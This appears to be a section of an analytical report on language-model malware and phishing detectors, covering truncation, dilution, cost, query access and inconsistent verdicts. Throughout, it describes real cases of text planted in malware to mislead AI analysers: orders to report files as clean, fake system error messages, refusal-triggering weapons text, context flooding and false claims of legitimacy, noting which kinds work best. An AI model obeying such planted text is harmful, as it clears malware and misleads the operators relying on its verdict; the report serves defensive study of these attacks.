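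Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, who work for Socket, a company that scans software packages, collected 4,884 files from npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Half of the files were malicious, including 166 of the 512 that had more than 25,000 tokens. With one request per file, each of three models could read only about 70% of these large files.

They counted every unread file as benign, because a registry the size of npm would have too many to check by hand. DeepSeek V4 Flash left 155 of the large files unread and missed 57 malicious files in total, so at least 98 of the unread files were harmless. Flagging every unread file would have raised the false positive rate on large files from zero to at least 28%. Length is also a poor sign of malware. Harmless files in this collection were about twice as likely as malicious ones to exceed 25,000 tokens, partly because developers often bundle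 many libraries into a single file.

A model may also overlook a short malicious passage in a file that fits within its input limit, a problem called dilution. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) refers to "lost-in-the-middle" failures on long code. In *MalTotal*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect with 250 malicious code repositories in five programming languages. They gave DeepSeek-V3 each repository in three forms: whole, reduced to the files that call sensitive functions, and reduced to a passage cut out by hand.

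Of the JavaScript repositories that fitted, the model missed 16.3% when it read the whole repository and 2.0% when it read only a hand-cut passage. In the other four languages, it missed at most one repository each, even when reading everything, so dilution had a clear effect only in JavaScript. A selection step could at best match the results for the hand-cut passages, because the person cutting them already knew where the malicious code was. This pilot test included no harmless repositories.

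Length caused far more trouble. A quarter of the whole repositories (25.2%) were too long to fit, and Zhao and colleagues list these separately from the misses. Their percentages imply nine misses among the repositories that did fit. A pipeline that fails open would let through those nine and the 63 that didn't fit, or 72 of 250 (29%).

### Cloudflare's hundred scripts

Cloudflare (2026) measured the effects of planted text and file size on the same samples. In March 2026, researchers at the company, which hosts customers' scripts on its Workers service, found a script with thousands of lines of repeated comments, in several languages, telling AI reviewers the code was harmless. Comments are notes for human readers and do not affect what a program does. In an early test on snippets of about 2,000 tokens, such comments mostly made models more suspicious.

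The main study, published in April, used 100 scripts that the company had confirmed as malicious or abusive. Just over half were phishing pages and about a third were proxy or tunnelling tools. The researchers inserted between 1 and 1,000 false claims of legitimacy, written in English, Estonian, Arabic, Chinese or Russian, at random points in each script. Seven unnamed models (four cheaper and three flagship) then judged 23 versions of each script.

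Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls, but seven models reading 23 versions of each of 100 scripts would make only 16,100. It also reports 789 valid replies for the unaltered scripts, when seven models could give at most 700. An eighth model would explain both totals, but Cloudflare doesn't mention one.

Its main result about the comments compares replies by the share of the script that the comments took up:

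| Share of script made up of planted comments | Valid replies | Scripts detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1% to 10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25% to 50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

The table has no row for 10% to 25%. Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can nudge a model towards "benign", while a large number gives the attacker away. It calls the range under 1% the "bypass zone". But a fixed number of comments takes up a small share of a large script and a large share of a small one, so the rows also sort the scripts by size. The same study shows how much size matters:

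| Script size | Scripts | Detected, no comments | Detected, 1 comment | Detected, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Average detection, weighted by the number of scripts in each row, was 66.8% with no comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20. Comments also changed detection little within each size group. The largest fall, from 70.8% to 63.6%, is based on three scripts. Scripts over 3 MB lost about five points with 20 comments, and the smallest scripts gained about five.

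The "bypass zone" may therefore be mostly an effect of size. If the comments had no influence and the row under 1% differed only in leaving out the 36 smallest scripts, where even one comment can take up more than 1%, its detection rate would be 51.5%. That is the average for the other 64 scripts with nothing planted in them, and it is slightly below the 53.3% that Cloudflare attributes to the comments. The study doesn't give the row's true mix of scripts. The row probably includes some small scripts with one short comment, and it would include versions with many comments only if the script was very large.

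The high detection rates for scripts that are more than a quarter comments need the same correction. Such scripts are either fairly small or have a very large number of comments, and the models caught nearly all scripts under 500 KB even without comments. Very large numbers of comments do seem to have raised detection somewhat. With 1,000 comments, average detection across the seven models rose from 68.0% to 74.6%, and five of the models improved. At that volume, average detection ranged from 73% with Estonian comments to 78% with Russian ones, though one model flagged 14 percentage points more scripts with Russian comments than with English ones.

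The best evidence that the comments can work comes from one cheaper model. Its detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments on the same scripts, so script size can't explain the fall. But the 90% is odd because this model had the smallest context window, 376 KB, and could read at most an eighth of any script over 3 MB. If it gave a verdict on every script, it must have flagged at least 23 of the 33 largest, while the other models flagged about a tenth of them on average. It may have been prone to labelling scripts malicious, and the comments may have made it less so.

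The study can't settle this because it included no harmless scripts, so even a detection rate of 98.9% doesn't show how often the model would produce false positives. The baseline is also hard to interpret, since a model might reasonably classify a proxy tool as non-malicious even though it breaks a hosting company's rules.

The fall to 17.6% for the largest scripts is the strongest result, but its cause is unclear. Cloudflare says that malicious lines can get lost among harmless library code even when the whole script fits in the model's window. However, the largest window in the test was 2.8 MB, so no model saw all of any script over 3 MB, and the researchers cut 47 of the 100 scripts for at least some of the models. The models may have missed some malicious lines only because the researchers had cut them. Separating the two causes would require each model's results on the scripts that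 fitted, which the study doesn't publish.

It also leaves malformed replies out of the comment-share table. With 1,000 or more comments, two of the flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal. Some models did the same on phishing pages that Koide and colleagues flooded with text. A pipeline that accepts a script when the model gives no usable verdict would have let more scripts through than the table suggests.

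### Repairing the input

Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before the model reads a script and calls this "highly effective", but reports no test of it. By its own figures, deletion would hardly change average detection, because scripts without comments were about as hard to judge as those with 20. It could help a model that comments mislead as easily as the cheaper one above. Deletion also removes evidence, since small scripts with 20 comments were slightly easier to catch. Cohen suggests treating an attempt to manipulate the analyser as a warning sign, and software could record such comments before deleting them. Attackers can also put the same words into text strings or variable names, which can't always be deleted because the program may need them to run.

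Selecting code before cutting the file has better evidence behind it. *CASHEWS* is a program that undoes common forms of encoding, separates bundled libraries, keeps code that can affect sensitive operations such as sending data, and shortens very long strings and names. It also removes comments. If the result is still too long, the analyser sends the three parts that contain the most sensitive operations. The table gives results for the 512 large files, with one request to the model where possible:

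| Model | Input | Files read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Original | 69.5% | 36.7% | 1.2% |
| | Processed | 78.5% | 27.7% | 1.2% |
| | Processed, or top three parts | 100% | 21.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 69.7% | 34.9% | 0.0% |
| | Processed | 78.5% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| | Processed, or top three parts | 100% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Original | 69.7% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
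| | Processed | 78.5% | 24.1% | 0.3% |
| | Processed, or top three parts | 100% | 15.7% | 0.9% |

The models read part of every malicious file but still missed between a sixth and a fifth of them. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found that the malicious part sometimes ranked fourth or lower, so the analyser never sent it to the models. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew the selection rules could try to get the malicious code discarded, but they did not measure how often this would work.

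Processing shorter files can cause a model to miss more malware. Across all 4,884 files, processing raised the share of malware that GPT-5.6 Luna missed from 7.3% to 8.5% with a single request, and from 9.5% to 13.2% in a workflow with several stages. Operators would do better to process only files above a certain size.

*Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) reports that sending the model only selected code improved its precision and eased the length limit. *SkillGate* (2026), a detector for malicious instruction files aimed at coding assistants, searches for suspicious patterns and sends the model up to 8,000 characters of text from around them. It skips the 67% of files that contain no such pattern, which saves money but means that the model never sees a malicious file the search has missed. Datadog, a software-monitoring company, had its detector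 judge each code change in a single request until large changes pushed against the context limit. It then switched to having the model investigate in several steps.

### When no verdict arrives

Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a null result and sending the file to conventional analysis, a sandbox or a person. The gateway that Cisco Talos describes automatically detects refusals and passes the refused request to a less restricted model that the operator controls. The operator may then have to maintain two systems, and the two models may interpret the same request differently. Cisco Talos also warned in its newsletter that handing cases to people takes time, which may let an attacker complete the attack.

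A gateway that checks only for refusals won't detect a truncated file, because the model still returns an ordinary label for the part it received. The evidence builder has to record how much of the file it sent, and the pipeline has to treat a partial reading as a missing verdict. At least 98 of the 2,442 harmless npm files, about 4%, were too long for DeepSeek V4 Flash to read in one request. Under this rule, they would go to a second system or a person, along with any malicious files that were too long.

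## What have attackers tried, and has it worked?

Malware authors have been writing messages to AI analysers since at least early 2025. Security companies have found them in scripts, Windows and macOS programs, and software packages. Most reports show the planted text and infer its purpose. Few test whether it works, and no public report appears to document a deployed security product that cleared a malicious file because of planted text.

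### Skynet and a copied comment

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal a Windows program that its author had named Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the program as half-finished. It checks whether it is in a sandbox, sets up a proxy through the Tor anonymity network, and prints on the screen the data it is supposed to steal. It also contains a string telling any model that reads it to forget its instructions, behave like a calculator and reply that it has found no malware.

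Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. *AI Evasion*, a companion post from Check Point, adds that the company's own analysis system flagged the file as malicious and pointed out the attempted injection. We can infer little about other models from these few tests of one file, and Check Point's researchers thought the prompt was badly written. They could only speculate about the motive, which might have been practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement. The Stack reports that the variable holding the text was named with an obscenity about AI, which fits a personal statement.

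Check Point called Skynet the first attempted proof of concept, but an older example later came to light. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a Cisco Talos survey of malware collected from January 2025 onwards, Fetterman (2026) names FRUITSHELL as the first of its kind. FRUITSHELL is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A two-line comment at the top tells AI systems that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. The comment combines an order with a false claim of legitimacy, which is easy to check because nothing in the script generates prime numbers.

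Google's threat intelligence group reported FRUITSHELL in active use. In the 15 months after its first submission to VirusTotal, Talos found a comment from FRUITSHELL, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of the nine was a variant of FRUITSHELL, and they ranged from simple scripts to an advanced collection. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), Talos also traced one similar piece of text to a red-team instructor, who teaches people to test defences by attacking them. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers.

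Several attackers copied the comment, so they evidently thought it worth adding, but it took only two lines. An attacker whose script gets through rarely learns which defence it met or whether the comment made any difference.

### Novels hidden in phishing emails

In May 2026, the email security company Sublime Security described phishing emails with large amounts of innocent text hidden in their HTML, in a font too small for a person to read. IT Brew reports that one email contained an Adidas newsletter and another an entire romance novel. Luke Wescott, a threat detection engineer at Sublime, told the site that he had first seen the tactic about three months earlier and had counted a few dozen unique cases that week. He said "We did not see it work", but he could imagine a situation in which it would.

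Sublime believes that the senders are trying to fool AI systems, but the text isn't addressed to a model and contains no claims about the email. The technique resembles the attack that Lowd and Meek tested two decades ago, but uses a whole document instead of a list of chosen words. A sender could use it without knowing whether the recipient's filter adds up word weights or relies on a language model. The number of cases therefore doesn't show how many senders were targeting language models.

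For a language model, the main danger is probably long text, which could cause truncation or dilution. Ordinary software can help both kinds of detector by measuring font size and discarding text that no recipient could see.

### Text meant to stop the analysis

The next three cases are mainly attempts to keep the model from finishing its analysis. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, June 2026) quotes an analysis of a malicious JavaScript file that opens with a long comment. The comment contains fake system instructions and passages about nuclear and biological weapons, intended to trigger a model's safety rules. The computer skips the comment and runs the encoded malware that follows.

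According to the quoted analysis, if a weak pipeline sends the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted, the model might refuse, become confused, or reach a verdict before it gets to the malware. The analysis includes no test of these outcomes. Fixed detection rules, measurements of randomness and behavioural rules still work on the file, according to the same analysis, so the trick threatens only systems that rely on a language model first.

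ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) seems to describe the same discovery, which Socket made in malicious Python packages. In the same broader campaign, the security company StepSecurity found text telling any model that read the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. The attackers may have combined refusal triggers with instructions because they didn't know which kind of analyser they would face. ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window. None of these accounts reports that a scanner failed as a result.

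macOS.Gaslight, a program that steals data from Macs, uses a more elaborate method. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* attributes it with high confidence to a group of attackers aligned with North Korea. It contains 3.5 KB of text made up of 38 fabricated system messages. Infosecurity Magazine explains that they imitate the internal notices of an AI triage tool, warning of expired tokens, memory and disk errors, repeated failures and injection flaws that don't exist. Earlier examples used a single block of planted text.

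These messages make false claims about the analyser instead of the file. A false report that the session has broken down might make a model stop, even if the model would never classify the file as harmless. However, the software running the analysis could check these claims more easily than a claim about what a program is for. For example, it can detect whether its disk is full.

Nobody seems to have published evidence that the messages worked. Paganini (2026) writes in *macOS.Gaslight* that someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal on 22 May and that static engines still did not detect it in late June. The planted text cannot explain most of these misses, because conventional engines do not interpret fake error messages and process the 38 messages as just 3.5 KB of extra bytes. SentinelLABS found the file because of an update to XProtect, macOS's built-in malware scanner, which matches files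 against known patterns.

Later summaries can report an attacker's aim as a result. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states as fact that the messages cause triage models to misinterpret or abort their analysis, "enabling data theft and system compromise". SentinelLABS describes only what the messages were "built to" do. The theft happens on the victim's Mac and doesn't depend on an analyst's model, although a failed analysis could delay the malware's discovery.

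In September 2026, ESET described a simpler refusal trigger, which it named GuardBreaker. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used a script to install a malware downloader on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asks for help with building a nuclear weapon. According to ESET, the group wanted a scanner's model to refuse and stop before it reached the malicious code.

GuardBreaker is good evidence that attackers in a real operation expected a language model to read their files. ESET notes that the same group had checked victims' computers for standard analysis tools in other attacks, so it was already trying to avoid analysts. But a one-line comment takes so little effort to add that it doesn't show the group knew how this target's defences worked. ESET names no scanner that stopped, and a refusal would have helped the attackers only if the pipeline let through files that the model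 refused to analyse.

### Talos's 35 per cent

Fetterman's survey covers 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, from the malware families FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This appears to be the only published success rate above zero for techniques taken from malware in circulation. Fetterman calls the method "cheap to add but inconsistently impactful".

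The summary at the top of Fetterman's post gives the 35% figure without naming the models, describing the pipelines or defining steering, and its meaning depends on all three. If steering includes refusals and lowered confidence, few of the steered runs may have ended with a "benign" label. None of GPT-5.5 Pro's downgrades in the *ALIBI* tests did. The 35% is also the rate for the best techniques, so a typical sample among the 84 may have had a much lower rate.

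Whether repeating an analysis helps also depends on how the successes were spread across the runs. Suppose a technique has a 35% chance of fooling a model each time, independently of earlier attempts. An operator who ran the analysis three times and took the majority verdict would be fooled about 28% of the time. An operator who passed a file only when all three runs called it harmless would be fooled about 4% of the time (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35), but would get more false alarms. If the technique instead always fools about a third of the models and never fools the rest, running the same model again would change nothing, and the operator would have to use a different one.

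Even a low success rate could make the text worthwhile for an attacker, because adding it takes almost no work and doesn't affect how the malware runs. The main drawback is that the text may make the file easier to detect, which Talos relies on to search for samples.

### Does readable text have to be detectable?

Attackers can use packing and encryption to hide a program's contents from an analyst, but they can't hide planted text this way because the model has to read it. Fetterman concludes that such text "must always be plaintext and therefore is always detectable".

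An attacker's text has to be readable when it reaches the model, but not in the original file. Some evidence builders decode strings before passing them on, and some phishing detectors give the model a screenshot, where the words are only pixels. A defender who searches just the raw file could miss text that the model sees. The remedy is to search the model's input, including any text that the model could read in an image.

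The second half is harder to defend, because software can find every sentence in a file without being able to identify the false ones. Text that addresses an AI system, gives it orders or imitates its system messages stands out because ordinary programs seldom contain anything like it, and all the malware described above includes such text. But a false claim of legitimacy may look exactly like the product name, company name and description in a legitimate program. A rule that flagged every file describing itself would flag a large share of legitimate software. The game strings that defeated Cylance's product were also readable and looked harmless.

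Talos's collection can't be used to test this, because Talos's search method favours overt text. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the search tool behind the survey. CAIRN searches metadata, such as extracted strings, sandbox behaviour records and antivirus labels, without downloading the files. It has up to 24 filters for different signs of AI use. The one for this kind of evasion looks for strings "explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems". Fetterman also defines the category as malware containing natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis. A program that merely described itself as a backup tool would fall outside that definition, and the filter would miss it.

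The claim that such text is always detectable is therefore nearly true by definition for the samples in the survey. CAIRN can also link files through shared features, such as their submitter or imported functions, so a less conspicuous sample might be found through its link to a known one. Someone would still have to notice that the sample's description was false and decide that the author had written it for a model. Malware posed as legitimate software to fool people long before language models existed, and the same false name could now mislead a model without the author intending it.

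Fetterman recommends building pipelines that treat text inside a sample "as evidence, never as instruction". This is sound advice against Skynet's order or Gaslight's fake messages. It does less against a false description, such as the one that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as evidence for most of the Windows files in the *ALIBI* tests. SentinelLABS advises developers to be prepared to keep hostile content out of the model altogether. An operator who did this with every product name and description would also lose accurate evidence that helps to clear legitimate programs.

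A better way to detect a false description is to compare it with the program. This immediately exposes FRUITSHELL's comment as false because the script is short and contains no code for prime numbers. The comparison is harder for a large program that contains both a working backup tool and something malicious.

### Attacks that nobody finds

If planted text persuades an analyser that a file is harmless, the file is less likely to reach a person who would read the text and write about it, so failed attacks are easier to find than successful ones. Suppose attackers release 1,000 malicious files with planted text, and 350 of them fool the analysers they meet. Investigators later find 80% of the failures, which is 520 files, but only 10% of the successes, which is 35. Successes would then make up 35 of the 555 known cases, or about 6%, although the true rate was 35%. The two discovery rates are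 invented, but any similar gap between them would also make the attacks look less successful than they were.

Most known cases were found without relying on a language model's verdict. Someone uploaded Skynet to VirusTotal, a pattern-matching scanner led researchers to Gaslight, and GuardBreaker was in a script from an attack that Ukraine's computer emergency response team had investigated. Investigators who work backwards from a break-in can find planted text even if it fooled a model. They are more likely to do so after a noisy attack, such as ransomware, than after a quiet theft of passwords.

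Later searches can also correct some of the bias. VirusTotal keeps the files that people submit, so Talos could find FRUITSHELL's comment in other scripts whatever verdict those scripts had received at the time. Such searches work for text that openly addresses an AI system. False descriptions are harder to search for, and in Choi and colleagues' test they were far more likely to succeed, so the record is probably less complete for the more effective kind of attack.

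Even a complete collection of files wouldn't show how often the attacks worked, because a file doesn't record the verdicts it received. Operators of AI scanners may have those verdicts in their logs, but they have little reason to publish cases where planted text fooled their product. Other companies benefit from stressing the weakness of AI used alone. ESET, which sells products that combine several kinds of detection, used GuardBreaker to make that argument. Neither interest makes the reports wrong, but together they leave a public record with many examples of planted text and hardly any evidence of whether it worked.

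The number of samples is also a poor guide to how common the attacks are. Talos counted 84 samples over 19 months, far fewer than the millions of new malware files that Microsoft reports blocking each day, but it counted only text that its methods could recognise. An upload to VirusTotal may also be someone's experiment, as Skynet seems to have been. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, checked whether AI-related malware in general had appeared on its customers' machines and networks. Its collection was broad enough to include cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in their file names. Its records ended in June 2025, the month of Check Point's report on Skynet, so they can't show how common planted text has become since then.

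## How do cost, speed and query access change the comparison?

Feature-based detectors are cheap enough to run on every sample, but language-model analysers often aren't. Operators therefore weaken their analysers to save money or run them on only some samples, so tests of a full-strength analyser can overstate the protection it gives in practice.

### Time and money per sample

Few timings for feature-based detectors have been published, but a model's size can be used to estimate its speed roughly. The detector Joyce and colleagues trained has 500 decision trees, each with up to 64 outcomes. Scoring a file takes about 3,000 yes-or-no comparisons if the trees are balanced, and at most 31,500. An ordinary processor can do that in well under a millisecond, so reading and parsing the file probably takes longer than scoring it.

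In the *MARS* test, Choi measured median times from 2.1 seconds (Gemma 4 31B) to 29.2 seconds (Qwen3.5 397B) for language models that gave a label directly. He estimated the cost at $3.22 to $6.06 per 1,000 files, based on token counts and assumed prices. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) describes a malware detector that takes about 42 seconds per program, including 31.5 seconds for its group of language models. Skipping the models cuts the total to about 4.5 seconds.

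Analysing a web page takes a similar time. *CLASP* (2025) reports 2.78 seconds per website and $3.18 per 1,000 websites for a system of language-model agents. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) reports 2.87 seconds per query for a Gemini model and 5.29 for a GPT model.

The lowest prices come from *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), in which three language models classified 1,500 emails at $0.03 to $0.10 per 1,000. Replies took 1.04 to 1.31 seconds on average. The models received only a few fields for each email, such as the sender, the subject line and an urgency score, but not the body, and about three in ten of their alarms were false. At 1.25 seconds each, 1,500 emails would take 31 minutes one after another, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite finished in about four, so several requests must have overlapped.

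Paying for a language model doesn't always improve accuracy. Choi also trained boosted trees on just five facts about each file: its processor type, size, entropy, and whether it was packed or signed. On Windows programs, the trees' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on malicious and on harmless files) was 93.6%, against an average of 92.4% for the six language models. On Linux programs, the language models scored higher, 90.9% to 88.8%. The trees had an advantage in this comparison because they trained on other files from the same collection, where processor type alone separated the two classes fairly well. On the 300 files the trees were least certain about, they were 71.0% accurate, while the language models scored between 84.0% and 94.0%.

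### An illustrative bill

Suppose a company checks 10 million web pages a day with a language model, using 4,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per page. The model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These are round numbers for illustration, but Goldenits, König and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection*, give similar prices for GPT-4o ($2.50 and $10). The daily cost in dollars is

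$$10^7\times\frac{4{,}000\times 2+300\times 10}{10^6}=110{,}000,$$

or about $40 million a year. If each page takes 14.65 seconds, as it did with GPT-5 inside Koide and colleagues' defended phishing detector, the number of analyses running at any moment is

$$\frac{10^7\times 14.65}{86{,}400}\approx 1{,}700,$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. This is an average, so busy hours would need more.

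The cost depends on the model. At the prices Choi assumed for Gemini 2.5 Flash ($0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens), the same work would cost $19,500 a day. Models that reason at length write longer replies. Qwen3.5 397B had a median of 2,519 output tokens in Choi's test, and replies of 2,500 tokens would raise the original $110,000 a day to $330,000. Koide and colleagues' defence would also add at least 573 input tokens per page, which costs about $0.00072 per page, or $7,200 a day at this volume.

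Attackers can also try to raise the cost and slow the system down by planting text that makes the model write very long replies, one of the attacks Koide and colleagues tested. If every reply reached 4,096 tokens, the limit Choi set, a page would cost about 4.5 times as much as in the example. A lower limit saves money but can cut off a reply before the verdict. Goldenits and colleagues allowed 1,000 tokens, and partly for that reason gpt-oss 20B, a small open model, gave no usable verdict in 108 of 200 runs.

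Sending only 1% of pages to the model would cut the cost to $1,100 a day and the load to about 17 analyses at a time. How the other 99% are classified would then depend entirely on whatever selected the 1%.

### Smaller models and shorter inputs

Operators can also save money by using smaller models. Goldenits and colleagues tested 15 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They dropped six for often failing to reply in the right format, and tested the other nine on 1,000 web pages, half of them phishing. The table shows five of these models, with false positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall. The times come from an earlier test on 40 pages, in which Llama ran on a faster graphics processor than the others.

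| Model | Seconds per page | Phishing caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 94.8% | about 17% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 95.1% | about 34% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.0 | 98.0% | about 86% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.8 | 90.9% | about 21% |
| Dolphin 3 8B | 0.9 | 50.6% | about 5% |

The smallest models in the table either flagged nearly everything or missed half of the phishing pages. On 10 million mostly harmless pages a day, even Llama 3.3 would raise about 1.7 million false alarms. These models weren't trained for the task, so an operator who trains one on labelled pages might get better results.

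Operators can also shorten the input. Goldenits and colleagues cut each page to at most 5% of its HTML. Keeping up to 50% took about 51% longer in total and made little difference to most of the larger models' verdicts on the 40 pages tested. However, none of those pages contained text planted to mislead the model.

The way this method shortens pages could help an attacker. It keeps links, images and metadata longest, and its list of parts to keep doesn't include forms or input fields. One page reached a DeepSeek model as little more than the title "Amazon" and an empty body. The model's response treated the lack of a login form as reassuring, although the shortening may have removed one. The method also discards comments and scripts, where an attacker could hide text, but Koide and colleagues found that text planted in a page's metadata was particularly effective. A shortened page may therefore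 contain less evidence against the attacker and proportionally more text that the attacker wrote for the model.

Analysers usually reduce the work by reading only some of a program's code. The detector in *Quantifiable Uncertainty* examines the five most complex functions, which keeps the time under a minute. The malicious code may be in other functions, and the malware's author has some control over which functions are complex.

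### Models that return only a number

Decision models, a newer kind of model, save time by not writing a reply. They read a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and return a probability for each answer in a single pass. The first, Jev, appeared in September 2026. Malik and colleagues found that Jev took 0.58 seconds per email and cost $0.015 per 1,000 emails, about half the price of the cheapest language model they tested. It caught 98.0% of the phishing emails but also flagged 290 of the 760 legitimate ones (38%).

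*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) tested eleven such models and two ordinary language models on Windows programs. When asked whether a file was malicious, the models did poorly, with areas under the ROC curve (AUC) from 0.40, which is worse than guessing, to 0.86. Asking 32 narrower questions about behaviour and combining the answers with boosted trees improved the results for every model. The best system combined those answers with a classifier trained on one model's internal representation of the file, and had an AUC of 0.9946. It caught 93.47% of the malware when it flagged 1.45% of harmless files, but only 59.15% when it flagged 0.1%. A classifier trained on the facts extracted from each file, without a language model, had an AUC of 0.9901.

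The last step of this system is a feature-based detector that uses a language model's answers as its features. This gives the operator an adjustable threshold, which an ordinary written verdict doesn't. But an attacker can try to change those answers by altering the program or planting text, so the system may have the weaknesses of both approaches.

The savings also disappear if the cheap model sends too many cases elsewhere for a decision. Basciano and colleagues cite a prompt-injection detection test in which Jev could keep its misses to 1% only by sending on 92.55% of the inputs.

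### Query access and rehearsal

In Lowd and Meek's study, a spammer who made more than 60,000 queries needed to add far fewer words to get past the filter than one who made none. How easily an attacker can make that many queries depends mostly on where the detector runs. If it is installed on the attacker's own machine, 60,000 tests of a boosted-tree model would take little time, and the detector's maker might never find out.

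A hosted detector can limit and log queries. At the illustrative price and speed above, 60,000 analyses would cost about $660 and take ten days one at a time. A criminal group could afford this and could run many analyses at once. The log is probably a bigger obstacle, because thousands of slightly different versions of one file from the same account are easy to notice. Hosting doesn't hide verdicts completely, though, since anyone who opens a mailbox with an email provider can see which messages reach the inbox.

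Both language models and feature-based detectors can be hosted centrally or run locally. Email providers host feature-based filters, and an operator can install a small language model on each computer. But large models need expensive hardware, so companies usually host them centrally, which gives these models an advantage over antivirus products that run on customers' machines.

Language models lose some of this advantage because the same few models are available to everyone. An attacker can buy access to the commercial model that an analyser uses, or download it if its weights are public, and test attacks on it without querying the analyser. The provider of a commercial model could notice this testing, but nobody else can observe tests on a downloaded copy. The attacker still lacks the operator's prompt and evidence builder, which matter because Koide and colleagues' defence removed nearly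 all of GPT-5's failures on the pages they built. Koide and colleagues and Goldenits and colleagues both published their prompts, so an operator who copies one loses part of this protection.

An attacker without access to the target model has to develop the attack on a different one and rely on it transferring. Attacks transferred well against feature-based detectors in the tests by Demetrio and colleagues and by Lan and Nait-Abdesselam. Planted text transferred less well in the *ALIBI* test, where the false claim that fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro never got a "benign" verdict from GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. This is weak evidence because the test covered only one claim, which nobody had adjusted for the other two models.

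### What an explanation gives away

How much an attacker learns from each query depends on what the detector returns. A label shows only whether a change worked, while a score also shows whether it helped a little. *ADS-C* (2026) describes how an attacker can also train a copy of a classifier on the probabilities its public interface returns, at a fraction of the original cost, and then query the copy without limit. *ADS-C* also tests a defence that distorts the probabilities to make them less useful for training. When the classifier was overconfident, the defence did nothing at low strength, and at high strength its benefits didn't justify its drawbacks.

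A written explanation can show an attacker which evidence counted against a sample, so the attacker doesn't have to work it out from many scores. In the *ALIBI* test, Claude Opus 4.7's explanations often flagged the planted claim itself as suspicious. An attacker who read this would learn why the attempt had failed, which the label "malicious" alone would not show. No published experiment seems to have measured how many queries an explanation saves an attacker. The saving may be smaller than it seems, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

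Operators can keep explanations for their own analysts and return only a label to whoever submitted the file.

### The same file, a different verdict

A feature-based detector gives the same score for the same file every time, until someone updates the detector. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so their answers can vary. Choi gave three models the same 30 Windows programs ten times each, with the randomness setting close to its minimum. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same decision about whether to raise an alarm in all ten runs for 21 programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 26 and GLM-5.2 for 27. Linux programs were easier, and two of the three models never changed their decision on the 29 tested.

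Turning the randomness off completely may not make a model's answers consistent. Goldenits and colleagues did so and found that some models still answered differently on the first run than on later ones, so they discarded the first run.

Variation between runs gives attackers extra chances. Suppose an analyser flags a certain file 90% of the time, independently on each run. If an attacker sends the unchanged file to ten organisations that use this analyser, the chance that at least one lets it through is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Ten copies of the same boosted-tree model would all give the same answer. An organisation can store its first verdict and reuse it for identical files, but a tiny change to the file would get around this. Variation also makes testing a file before an attack less reliable, because a file that passed once may not pass again.

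Verdicts can also change when the provider changes the model. The model names in Choi's test were general labels rather than dated versions, and one hosting service didn't disclose its hardware or how far it had compressed the models. The provider withdrew two models after he had tested them, so he left them out of the main comparison. When he later reran the malicious files on the remaining models, the alarm decision was the same 98.0% of the time and the exact label was the same 91.8% of the time. He couldn't tell how much of the difference came from randomness and how much from changes by the provider.

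A replacement model may also need new settings. In Choi's method of adding up claims, the best threshold for calling a file harmless ranged from 1.75 to 6.1 across models. An operator can catch such changes by regularly rerunning a fixed set of known samples, or prevent them by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Antivirus companies also update feature-based products without asking their customers, but a company that trains its own classifier can keep the old version as long as it likes.

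### Private files

Using a hosted language model usually means sending the sample, or evidence from it, to an outside company. The sample might be an employee's email or a confidential document that an earlier filter flagged by mistake. Sending less exposes less private data but also gives the model less evidence. Malik and colleagues' models received no message bodies, which may be one reason they raised so many false alarms.

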